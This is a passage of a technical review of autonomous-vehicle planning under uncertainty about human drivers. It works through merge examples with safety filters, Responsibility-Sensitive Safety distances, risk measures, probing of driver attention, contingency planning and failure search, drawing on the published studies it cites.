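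If both cars stay in one lane, the merge has a simple solution. Let d be the gap, w the closing speed, a_R the car's maximum acceleration and a_H the driver's. While the driver is closing in and a_R is larger than a_H:

V = d − w² / (2(a_R − a_H))

With a_R = 3 m/s² and a_H = 1 m/s², V is 15 − 6.25 = 8.75 m at the moment of the merge, so the car could escape forwards even if the other driver deliberately accelerated at it, as long as the lane ahead was clear. The result depends heavily on the assumed acceleration limits. If the other driver might accelerate at 2 m/s², V falls to 2.5 m. At 2.5 m/s², V is −10 m, and the planner would have to refuse the merge.

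### A filter that acts only at the boundary

A safety filter uses V to decide when to interfere with the planner. While V is well above zero, the car follows its plan. When V falls to a small buffer ε, the filter permits only steering and acceleration commands that keep V from falling further, whatever the other driver does next.

In the merge, V falls by 5 m every second while the driver holds speed. An attentive driver brakes after 1.0 s, when V is still 3.75 m, and the filter never acts. With a distracted driver, V reaches zero after 1.75 s, and the filter makes the car accelerate at 3 m/s². If the car keeps accelerating at that rate, a driver who keeps holding speed comes no closer than about 2 m. The filter has the same deadline as a planner that tries to detect a late response. But it raises no false alarm about the attentive driver, because it doesn't have to decide whether a driver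 is distracted.

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) tested such a filter on a full-size car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as vehicles do where motorway entrances and exits overlap. For safety, the other car was virtual. A person drove it with a joystick and sometimes swerved blindly towards the real car. Average speeds were about 8 m/s (29 km/h). The planner updated its path about three times a second, and the filter ran a hundred times a second.

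Tests compared the filter with a controller that only followed the planner's path and with one that switched to the best possible evasive manoeuvre near the boundary. The path-following controller did not react to the intrusion. The switching controller braked heavily and swerved far outside the lane. With the filter, the car braked and swerved less than with switching, and its safety score was almost as good. The score measured how far and for how long V fell below zero. In a separate simulation, a controller assumed that the other driver would keep a constant speed and heading, and it steered into a position where it could no longer avoid a collision.

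### Why the guarantee failed on the real car

In theory, V should never have fallen below zero with either the filter or the switching controller, but it did with both. In one run it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. Leung and colleagues attribute this mainly to their calculation of V, in which the car could change its steering angle instantly, whereas the real steering needed about two seconds to move from one limit to the other. The merge example has the same weakness. If the car took half a second to begin accelerating, V would be −2.5 m by then.

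A larger buffer would have given the steering more time, but V was only about 0.5 m when the cars drove normally side by side, so a buffer above that would have blocked the lane swap even with a considerate driver. Even the 0.05 m buffer caused needless swerves when the other car stayed in its lane but drove slightly off-centre. The calculation was too pessimistic about the human's car, which it allowed to change its turning instantly, and too optimistic about the automated one.

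A more detailed model would help with both errors, but the computation grows very quickly. The grid used seven quantities to describe the two cars, had about 10 million points and took roughly 70 hours to compute. Two more quantities with nine grid values each would multiply the number of points by 81. The result also covers only one other vehicle, and the researchers assumed its speed and sustained control limits were no greater than the automated car's.

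### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some designers limit what they count as the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by traffic cannot ensure that nobody hits it. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead requires that the automated car never cause a crash and that it be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' "reasonable" mistakes.

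The best-known rule in RSS sets the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes it out as:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at rate a during the response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

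Take a rear car at 25 m/s and a front car at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². With a response time of 1 s, the four terms are 25, 1, 91 and 25 m, and the first three minus the last give about 92 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances:

| Assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Rear driver responds after 1 s | 92 m |
| Responds after 2.5 s | 156 m |
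| Responds after 5 s, about the time it takes to read a text | 278 m |
| Responds after 1 s but brakes at only 3 m/s² | 123 m |
| Responds after 1 s, and the front car holds its speed | 12 m |

This kind of "worst case" therefore includes a model of the other driver. When the automated car follows someone, ρ is the car's own response time, which its engineers can measure. After a merge, the human is behind the car, so ρ is a guess at that person's response time. A gap of 92 m protects against a driver who accelerates towards the car for one second, but not against one who reads a message for five seconds.

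The last row shows that most of the required distance comes from allowing for the front car to brake. In the merge, the automated car is the front car and controls its own braking. If it could rule out braking, the 15 m gap would be large enough for a following driver who responds after 1 s, but one who takes 2.5 s would still need 31 m. It can rule out braking only when the road ahead is clear.

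Formal proofs still depend on assumptions about how drivers respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification (mathematical proof of a system's properties) to the RSS rules for two cars in one lane. The rules require cars closer than the safe distance to respond in a prescribed way, which a driver who has not looked up will not do in time. Whether a 2.5 s delay counts as a reasonable mistake is a policy question, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want companies and regulators to settle the parameters together.

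### Excessive caution

At 25 m/s, a car covers 92 m in 3.7 s. On a busy motorway, a car that required such a gap before moving left would probably stay behind the truck. If it did change lanes and tried to keep that gap ahead, other drivers would probably move into the space and make it slow down again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic.

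People routinely drive in ways that a worst-case calculation forbids. Besides simulating the roundabout and highway encounters with a distracted driver, Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers. Even when they narrowed the limits to the controls that the other driver went on to use, the calculation was stricter than real driving, partly because it assumes that the other driver uses those controls to cause a collision. The comparison doesn't prove that the human drivers were safe, since people accept risks that usually come to nothing.

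If the safety limits are strict enough, the planner may find no permissible movement. In dense traffic, the positions the surrounding cars could reach can cover every path, and a car that stops could still be hit from behind. The software still has to send a command to the wheels, so Leung and colleagues let their controller break the safety limit at a high penalty. The controller then always returned an answer, which keeps the car under control, but the limit is no longer guaranteed to hold.

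### Fallbacks that endanger the driver behind

Designers often make stopping the fallback for a planner that has run out of options, but it can be the most dangerous choice on a fast road. Suppose the merge has succeeded and the other driver is following 30 m behind the automated car, with both at 25 m/s. The planner's confidence in its plan then drops, and the car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². An attentive driver who brakes equally hard after 1.0 s stops 5 m short of it. A driver who takes 2.5 s to brake hits it while travelling 20 m/s (72 km/h) faster. If the car had braked at only 2 m/s², the same late driver would have closed 8 m of the 30 m gap.

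RSS would permit the sudden stop, because it makes the rear driver responsible for keeping enough distance. That rule may determine who is to blame, but it does not prevent the crash. Zoox's vehicles posed the same risk when they braked unnecessarily in front of motorcyclists.

A safety filter can also produce this kind of fallback. When Leung and colleagues added a second filter for a roadside wall, the simulated car swerved away from the other vehicle and then braked almost to a standstill to avoid the wall. A filter that treated the wall as a fixed limit on the planned path brought the car back smoothly. The simulation had no driver behind the car, and neither version would have accounted for one. Before adopting a fallback, designers therefore need to check that it is safe if a driver behind reacts late, as well as that it avoids the original danger.

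### Excluding only very unlikely actions

A planner can be less cautious if it uses an agent model to rule out some actions. Nakamura and Bansal do this by narrowing or widening the limits according to model confidence. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule. At each step, it discards actions whose probability under the model is below a threshold δ and treats the rest as equally possible. The predicted set then contains every place the person could reach through the remaining actions.

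Forecasts that draw a new random action at every step assign a very low probability to a long run without braking. Under the threshold rule, an action whose probability stays above δ remains possible however often the driver repeats it, so the planner guards against a driver who never brakes.

The researchers tested the rule with a small wheeled robot and a walking person. The robot's model contained two possible goals for the person, but the person walked straight between them. The robot collided with the person when it used an ordinary probabilistic forecast, because the model gave too little probability to the middle path. When it used the full reachable set, it had to leave the test area to stay clear of the person. With the threshold rule, it changed course early and reached its goal safely.

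In *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2021) measured the size of their predicted area in simulation. When the person's walking varied from direct to random, this area averaged about 45 percent of the full reachable set and was roughly twice as large as the probabilistic forecast. It contained the person's true path more reliably than the forecast did. These averages come from only seven starting positions for each level of randomness.

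The result can change abruptly with the threshold. In the earlier confidence example, a driver with β = 2 has a 0.018 probability of keeping speed instead of braking. A threshold of 0.02 discards that action and leaves no protection against a distracted driver, while a threshold of 0.01 keeps it and guards against a driver who holds speed throughout. The method works if the model can separate likely actions from unlikely ones, even if its exact probabilities are wrong. A model containing only attentive drivers may fail to do even this.

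Bansal and colleagues also used reachability to calculate how long a robot should keep guarding against two explanations of someone's behaviour. In their example, the robot assigned a 90 percent probability to the person walking randomly, but the person was walking straight. The robot needed between 3.2 and 11.2 s to become 90 percent confident in the correct explanation, depending on how informative the person's movements were, whereas the car in the merge has 1.75 s.

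### A small weight on the worst outcome

Instead of forbidding every plan that could end badly, a planner can count the worst outcome as part of the score:

score = (1 − w) × expected value + w × worst value

Suppose the car can merge now into the 15 m gap, for a value of 1, or wait for a 20 m gap, for a value of 0.9. The agent model contains only attentive drivers, so it predicts that both merges will succeed. In the worst case, the other driver responds after 2.5 s and would hit the car in the smaller gap, for a value of −1,000, but would stop 3.3 m short of it in the larger one. Giving this case a weight of only 1 in 10,000 lowers the score of the immediate merge to 0.8999, which is below 0.9, so the planner waits for the larger gap.

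The small weight works here because a slightly slower plan avoids the crash. If the only alternative were to stay behind the truck, with a value of zero, the planner would merge whenever w was below 1 in 1,001. This is the break-even share of distracted drivers from the original example, because a weight on the crash has the same effect in the sum as a probability of meeting such a driver. Designers also have to decide what the worst case includes. If the driver might never look up and the car held its speed, both merges would end in a crash.

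### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk at caution level α is the average cost of the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes, rather than the cost of the single worst one. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the cost of the worst outcome in the model.

Suppose the agent model assigns a probability of 1 in 2,000 to a late response. Merging is then worth about +0.5 on average, so an ordinary planner merges. A planner with α = 0.9 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, where late responses make up 1 in 200. Merging is worth about −4 on average over that tenth, so the car waits.

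Ge, Schürmann and colleagues simulated a lane change with this measure in *Risk-aware motion planning for automated vehicle among human-driven cars*, a paper submitted to a 2019 conference. The automated car was 8 m ahead of a human driver in the next lane, and both were travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h). At α = 0.1 the automated car cut in immediately, relying on the driver to respond. At α = 0.9 it stayed in its lane for two 4 s manoeuvres to widen the gap, then changed lane.

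They also tried a crowded, slow setting in which the car had to change lanes within 80 m. At α = 0.05 it signalled, held its speed for one step, and then went ahead of or behind the human, depending on the driver's reaction. At α = 0.95 it accelerated because the human might also accelerate. It completed the lane change in the run they show, but they note that ignoring the human's response makes failure more likely. They show only single illustrative runs and give no crash rates, and the simulated driver always learned the car's intention in advance.

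Ge and colleagues present conditional value at risk as protection against an inaccurate model of human drivers. It protects against probabilities that are somewhat too low, because it can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 1/(1 − α), which is 10 at α = 0.9. But if the model gives a late response a probability of zero, multiplying it leaves it at zero. Conditional value at risk therefore offers no protection against behaviour outside the modelled class, whereas a separate weight on the worst outcome does.

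### Restricted Nash response

Research on games offers a more systematic compromise between exploiting a model and guarding against its errors. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything, including whatever hurts the player most, and then finds an equilibrium of that game. The result is the best response to the model when p = 1 and an ordinary equilibrium strategy that ignores the model when p = 0.

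Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Trust in the model (p) | Strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
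| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain while risking only a third of the loss. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling found a similar advantage in two-player Texas Hold'em poker. Their strategies still exploited an opponent's suspected weakness but were much harder to exploit than best responses.

The method transfers only partly to driving. A poker player can accept occasional losses because they average out over many hands, but later safe trips don't make up for a crash to the people in it. The method's free opponent does the most damage it can, which suits poker, where opponents try to win, but may be too pessimistic a model of a distracted driver, who is not trying to hit anyone. If the car can only merge now or stay behind the truck, the restricted Nash response merges only when trust in the model exceeds 1,000/1,001. The restricted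 Nash response, like the small weight on the worst outcome, is more useful when the planner has intermediate options, such as waiting for a larger gap.

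## Testing the other driver's attention and keeping an escape open

A planner that can't determine whether the driver behind is paying attention can make a small movement and check for a reaction, or it can start the lane change in a way that leaves time to avoid a collision. With either approach, it doesn't have to assume that the driver is distracted.

### Choosing movements for what they reveal

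Active information gathering, or probing, means moving the car to learn about another driver. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues built a planner that does this. It keeps a belief, which is the probability that the driver is attentive rather than distracted, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action it observes. It also predicts how each type of driver would respond to each movement the car could make, and favours movements to which the two types would respond differently.

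The planner measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the belief b:

H = −Σ b(type) × ln b(type)

With two types, H is 0.69 when both are equally likely and zero when the planner is certain. At each step the planner tries to maximise:

(H before − H after) + λ × driving reward

The driving reward includes avoiding collisions, and the researchers chose λ by experiment.

Suppose an attentive driver brakes 90 percent of the time when the car nudges towards their lane, and a distracted driver 10 percent of the time. If both types are equally likely at first, either reaction raises the probability of the matching type to 90 percent and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. If the car stays in its lane, both types hold their speed and the planner gets no information about the driver's type, so it chooses to nudge.

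One nudge is less useful if only 5 percent of drivers are distracted. If the driver brakes, the probability of distraction falls to 0.6 percent, still about six times the break-even share for the merge. If the driver doesn't brake, the probability rises only to 32 percent. Braking in response to two nudges would lower the probability to 0.065 percent if the responses were independent, but responses from one driver a second apart are not independent.

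Sadigh and colleagues tested three situations. On a highway, the autonomous car nudged into the lane of the driver beside it. An attentive driver would slow down or speed up to avoid the car, while a distracted one might keep the same speed. In the second situation, the car braked slightly in front of a driver in the same lane. In the third, it inched forward at an intersection to test whether the driver would slow down. The optimisation produced these movements without hand-written rules. In simulation, a passive version of the planner that stayed out of the driver's way and only observed sometimes misclassified distracted drivers as attentive, and vice versa.

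### The study with eight drivers

The researchers then replaced the simulated driver with eight people aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional driving simulator. Each person drove with the probing planner and with the passive one, once while paying attention and once while playing a game on a phone.

Averaged over both planners and the whole of each run, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted drivers. These averages understate how well probing worked by the end of a run, because they include the passive planner and the early part of each run, when there was little evidence. The probing planner's estimate was higher than the passive planner's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted drivers.

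The statistical tests look far stronger than eight people can justify. The F value, which compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, was 3,080 for attentive against distracted drivers. If the test had used one average difference per person, an F value this large would mean the gap of 0.32 varied between people by only about 0.02. The analysis more likely counted many moments from the same run as separate observations, which inflates F because neighbouring moments are nearly identical. The paper doesn't give the degrees of freedom needed to confirm this. The direction of the result is believable, but its size for drivers in general is unknown.

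The task was also easier than real traffic, because the attentive drivers were told to watch the road and avoid collisions, and the distracted drivers played a game throughout. The study measured the accuracy of the belief, so it does not show that probing prevents crashes. In the abstract of the 2018 journal version, Sadigh and colleagues add that probing improves efficiency, but they do not claim there that it prevents crashes.

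### Probing a driver who is not looking

Each of these probes creates a mild conflict and relies on the driver to resolve it. If the driver is looking down, the car has to resolve it instead. In the study, the car did this by moving back into its own lane, braking less, or stopping at the intersection and even reversing. But collision avoidance was only one term in the score, so a large enough reward for information could outweigh it. Sadigh and colleagues name safe exploration as a problem for future work.

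A gentler probe leaves more time before a collision but takes longer to show whether the driver behind is attentive. If the car is 15 m ahead of a driver in the same lane and suddenly slows by 2 m/s, Waymo's response-time formula predicts that an attentive driver will react about 2.2 s after the brake lights come on. Until then, an attentive driver looks the same as a distracted one. If the car slows by 5 m/s, the predicted reaction time falls to about 0.8 s, but a driver who never looks up reaches the car in 3 s instead of 7.5 s.

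The result of the probe may also be out of date by the time the car uses it. A driver can brake in response to the probe and be looking down again when the car moves over. Sadigh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the driver's internal state stays fixed during the encounter.

Probing a driver may change the driver's state. Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues studied this for people inside an automated car in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*. In an online game, 39 people identified objects for a simulated car, with and without arithmetic problems to distract them. The arithmetic slowed their responses by an average of 364 milliseconds. When they were distracted, a question meant to check their attention made them 154 milliseconds (7 percent) faster at identifying the next object, which appeared 10 seconds later. Without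 the arithmetic, the question had no significant effect. A nudge might similarly alert the driver of another car, which would make it useful as a warning even where it is a poor test of attention. Sadigh and colleagues raise the possibility that probing a defensive driver makes them more aggressive, but they did not test how people feel about being probed.

### One movement now, several continuations

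The merge also tests the other driver's attention, because an attentive driver brakes for the car and a distracted driver doesn't. A contingency planner prepares for both responses before the car moves, by computing a complete plan, or branch, for each behaviour it treats as possible. All the branches start with the same movement because the driver's behaviour is still uncertain. They separate at the branching time, when the driver's response should have made the behaviour clear.

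Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, write the problem in roughly this form:

minimise Σ w_b × cost(plan b)

Each plan must be safe if the other driver behaves as that plan assumes, and all plans must be identical before the branching time. The weight w_b, often the probability of behaviour b, affects the cost function but not the safety requirement, so a late response with a weight of 1 in 10,000 still needs a safe plan. The planner therefore doesn't need the exact share of distracted drivers, which it did need when it compared average values.

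The branching time is hard to choose. If it is too early, the planner relies on information it won't have yet. Setting it too late makes the car overcautious, because it has to keep all its continuations possible for longer. When the branching time lies beyond the planning horizon, a single plan has to suit every driver. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) points out that using one branching time also assumes the car learns everyone's intentions at the same moment. In a merge, the driver behind might reveal theirs a second before the driver ahead does.

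### How long the car can wait

If the lane ahead is clear and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it again has 1.75 s to start its escape, and an attentive driver brakes 0.75 s before that deadline. Whether the driver is attentive or distracted, the car first enters the left lane and holds 20 m/s. It keeps that speed if the driver brakes, and accelerates to 25 m/s if the driver still hasn't braked at 1.75 s.

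With this plan, a driver who takes 2.5 s to brake gets no closer than about 1.8 m, instead of hitting the car at 3.2 m/s. A driver who never looks up comes right up to the car's bumper, so a real planner would branch a little earlier.

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the latest branching time in a similar way. It applies maximum acceleration to the branch that takes the car furthest and minimum acceleration to the one that takes it least far, to find how long the car can keep both possible. In the merge, the result depends heavily on the car's acceleration:

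| Acceleration available | Latest time to start the escape | Time left after an attentive driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 2.2 s | 1.2 s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.5 s | none |

At 1 m/s², the car would have to accelerate before it could tell an attentive driver from a distracted one. Even at 2 m/s², a half-second delay in the car's own response would leave only 0.25 s to recognise the braking.

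An escape makes merging much more valuable. With 5 percent distracted drivers and no escape, the merge was worth about −49. Suppose that having to accelerate to escape lowers the value of a completed merge from 1 to 0.8. If the escape always works, merging is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. Merging remains worthwhile as long as the escape fails in fewer than about 1 in 50 late responses.

A second truck in the left lane, also travelling at 20 m/s, limits this escape if the car has to stay at least 10 m behind it. Accelerating to 25 m/s brings the car 6.25 m closer to the truck. If the truck is 10 m ahead, the car can't accelerate, and the late driver hits the car at 3.2 m/s as before. If the truck is 20 m ahead, the escape works for a driver who brakes after 2.5 s. But if the driver keeps looking down, the car uses up its spare 10 m within 5 s of the merge and is then caught between the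 two vehicles.

Before it merges, a contingency planner finds that it can't complete the branch of its plan for a distracted driver, so it stays behind the first truck. A system that looks for a fallback only after the driver has failed to brake may already be in what Zheng and colleagues call the inevitable failure set, the positions with no way out.

### Planning over hidden driver types

Drivers differ in more than attention, and a planner can represent many types of driver at once. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) gave each simulated driver hidden settings such as desired speed, politeness and a following gap between 1 and 2 s. The automated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 m.

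They treated this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for decisions where part of the situation is hidden. The planner estimated each driver's settings from their movements, then searched possible futures, taking into account that later observations would improve its estimates.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared this planner with two simpler ones, using 5,000 simulations for each setting. The first treated every driver as normal, and it often reached the lane in time but caused many unsafe situations. The second accounted for how the settings varied between drivers but planned as if it could never learn more about any one of them. It was safe but reached the lane in at most 80 percent of runs. Compared with these two, the POMDP planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 percent.

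A situation counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or fell below 15 m/s. No run could end in a collision, because every simulated driver slowed or stopped in time. Sunberg and Kochenderfer chose such drivers because they found no suitable model of how people behave just before a crash. Their results therefore apply to timid and aggressive drivers and provide little evidence about distracted ones.

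Planning actions to learn about other drivers helped less than might be expected. The full planner clearly outperformed one that assumed it would know every driver's settings after a single step, but only when those settings were unrelated to each other. When fast drivers also tended to follow closely, a planner could infer the other settings from a few visible habits, and one that used only its average estimate did nearly as well as one that knew the true settings. The car seldom had to give up much to learn a driver's style. Attention is different because steady driving may not reveal it.

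The researchers also changed the actual range of drivers while leaving the planner's model unchanged. Performance fell when drivers were more varied than in the model, but fell only slightly when they were less varied. This is a good reason to include rare types in the model. But the widest test, which stretched the following gap to between 0.5 and 2.5 s, only added drivers who follow more or less closely, not drivers who stop responding.

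### Recent planners that decide when to stop probing

In control engineering, dual control means choosing actions both to make progress and to learn. Explicit dual control adds a bonus for information, as the 2016 planner did, while the implicit kind values information only as far as it improves the car's later driving. In the 2022 simulations in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, a planner with an explicit bonus had few collisions but consistently drove less well than the implicit one. In one run, the driver's hidden state changed after 6 s, and all the planners that did not probe collided. The implicit planner had approached along the centre of the road, where it could learn more and still go either way, and it avoided the driver with a sharp turn.

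Later work has applied dual control to merging. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) balances probing against efficient driving on a highway ramp. In an example in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a driver on the main road may be cautious or aggressive, and the car accelerates after 0.8 s to find out which. The driver yields, and the planner infers that the driver is cautious. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu's planner probes only when uncertainty about the driver could affect safety, and it uses conditional value at risk to check each probe.

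Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, tie the safety margin to what the car has learned. Their planner estimates one trait of the driver, and requires:

margin = basic margin + κ × variance of the estimate

where κ is a constant that the designers set. A second term in the planner's score penalises uncertainty. As the variance shrinks, the car gains less from probing and can also drive closer, so it moves from probing to merging without a separate rule for when to stop.

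The researchers reimplemented all the competing methods and tested each method, including their own, on 500 simulated lane merges and 500 simulated intersections. Their planner had 13 collisions in total, compared with 31 for their version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues, which keeps its safety limits fixed. Another dual-control planner had 15, a difference too small to matter, and finished sooner.

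A separate test removed parts of the planner, over 2,880 runs in total:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probing, with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions. Probing without the adaptive margin saved 1.7 s on average but caused about four times as many collisions. So in these tests, probing mainly reduced waiting. The adaptive margin removed most but not all of the extra risk from probing.

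None of the simulated drivers was distracted. Each had a fixed trait on a scale from cooperative to aggressive, and the planner's model never allows uncertainty about that trait to grow. If a driver responded well at first and then looked down, the car would therefore be leaving its smallest margin just as the driver stopped paying attention. The calculation also took 0.32 s on average in the merge, longer than the simulation's 0.1 s time step.

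### Drivers on no branch

Zheng and colleagues describe contingency planning as preparation for "known unknowns", events whose form the designers know but whose timing they don't. The safety requirement covers only behaviours that have a branch in the plan.

A missing branch is sometimes harmless. In the ramp example, a distracted driver fits neither the cautious nor the aggressive branch. A planner that misclassifies the lack of reaction as aggression will merge behind this driver, which is also the right response to distraction. In the motorway merge, branches for "brakes after 1.0 s" and "never brakes" also protect the car from a driver who brakes after 2.5 s.

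They don't protect the car from a driver who speeds up to close the gap. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² from the start and the car begins its escape at 1.75 s, they collide at about 6 m/s, nearly twice the speed of the original crash. If the planner added a branch for this driver, the car would have to start accelerating within 0.24 s of the merge. No driver has responded by then, so the car would have to accelerate in front of every driver or give up the merge. Adding a branch never gives the car more time to wait, and may give it less.

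A driver's behaviour can also change after the planner has chosen a branch. Suppose the driver brakes at 1.0 s, then looks down at 1.5 s and stops braking. A planner that still has a branch for distraction has until about 2.9 s after the merge to accelerate. Zheng and colleagues mention that a planner might treat a behaviour as settled once its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. A planner that dropped the distraction branch at that threshold would predict continued braking, and the driver would hit the car at 3.75 s.

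Learned planners can miss a branch by chance. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a neural network to sample several short first segments and several long continuations for each. Such a small sample of futures will usually leave out a rare late response. According to Zheng and colleagues, *CoPlanner* also weights all its scenarios equally and is not guaranteed to find a feasible next plan.

Zheng and colleagues recommend running a safety filter alongside the planner and ending every branch in a state from which the filter can keep the car safe. The filter does not need a branch for each behaviour, but if it assumes the other driver will not accelerate, it also fails to account for a driver who speeds up to close the gap.

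## Searching for failures and training against them

Before the car drives, engineers can have a computer search for actions by other drivers that make its planner fail. This can reveal behaviour the planner doesn't model, such as a driver speeding up to close a gap. The engineers can then change the planner or train it on the failures.

### How wrong the learned reward can be

In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) asked how far a driver's true reward could differ from the learned one before the autonomous car crashed. They used a leader-follower planner.

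Keep the car's plan fixed. Let R(u) be the learned reward for a sequence u of driver actions, and let u* be the sequence with the highest learned reward. The driver's true reward, R†, is unknown, but suppose it differs from R by less than δ for every sequence. A harmful sequence u is then possible if at least one such R† makes it the driver's best choice. A computer can't check every possible R†, because there are infinitely many. The theorem replaces that check with a simple test, under which u is possible exactly when:

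R(u) > R(u*) − 2δ

One direction of the proof takes a single line. If u is the driver's best choice under R†, then

R(u) > R†(u) − δ ≥ R†(u*) − δ > R(u*) − 2δ

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the driver prefers u to u*.

For the other direction, suppose u scores less than 2δ below u*. Pick a number c that is smaller than δ but at least half of that shortfall. Add c to the reward of u and subtract c from the reward of every other sequence. Now u scores at least as high as anything else, and no reward has changed by as much as δ. For example, if u* scores 10, u scores 9.9 and δ is 0.06, then c = 0.055 raises u to 9.955 and lowers u* to 9.945. (The published proof uses c = δ, which its own strict limit doesn't quite allow, but a slightly smaller c repairs it.)

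The computer can therefore search directly for the sequence of driver actions that gives the car the lowest reward while still passing the test. The search took a quarter of a second on average. The driver's true reward can have any form, so the search also covers drivers who care about something the engineers left out of the features. But it also admits very strange drivers, such as one who prefers a single path for no reason, so the result is pessimistic for a given δ.

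Sadigh and colleagues tried the search on two simulated manoeuvres that ended safely when the driver followed the learned reward. The search first found a collision at δ = 0.11 in a lane change, while δ = 0.025 was enough when the automated car crossed an intersection. The true thresholds may be lower, because the search can get stuck on a sequence that is only locally the worst, which the researchers suspect happened at the intersection. They also state that any reward at least 0.11 from the learned one leads to a collision in the lane change, but the theorem supports only the weaker claim that some reward at that distance does.

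These thresholds are in units of reward, not metres or seconds. If the engineers multiplied all the rewards by ten, the driver's best choice would stay the same, but the first threshold would become 1.1. The thresholds are easier to interpret through the noisy choice rule used to fit the reward, in which the probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward). If the rewards were not rescaled after fitting, a path 0.22 below the best one would be about 80 percent as likely as the best, and a path 0.05 below would be 95 percent as likely. The driving that leads to these collisions would then be fairly ordinary under the learned model.

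If the learned reward penalises crashes heavily, the search needs a far larger δ to include a distracted driver. In the earlier table of rewards for the merge, the driver's reward for holding speed in front of the merging car was 101 units lower than for braking, so the search would include a distracted driver who holds speed only if δ were above 50.5. But it would then also include a driver who deliberately accelerates into the car, if the reward penalises that crash no more heavily.

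### Estimating the error from people's preferences

The search needs a value for δ, which Sadigh and colleagues estimated by showing a person two driving paths and asking which was better. Suppose the learned reward scores path A 0.3 higher than path B, but the person prefers B. The errors in the two rewards must then differ by more than 0.3. If the person prefers A, the difference in that direction is less than 0.3. The method collects many answers and finds the distribution of differences that makes those answers most probable. The engineers then pick a value of 2δ that the differences rarely exceed.

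With 100 questions, the researchers settled on δ = 0.1. At this value, the planner narrowly passes the lane-change test but fails the intersection test by a factor of four. The paper gives 0.74 as the "confidence level" for this δ, but uses the same symbol elsewhere for the tolerated error. Even on the more favourable reading, that 0.74 is the confidence level, up to 26 percent of the differences could be larger than 2δ, whereas the theorem requires a limit that always holds.

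Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the paths people prefer may differ from the way they drive. This difference matters most for distracted drivers. A driver who texts at the wheel would probably still choose the path without a crash when asked to compare two. Because the questions measure preferences rather than attention, the estimated δ could be close to zero even for someone who brakes too late after failing to notice a hazard.

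### Feeding failures back into the planner

Once a search has found failures, the planner can avoid similar situations as it drives. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer built such a planner for a four-way intersection with one other vehicle (*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, 2025). They began with a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. About 800 million simulations over three weeks produced some 5,000 collisions.

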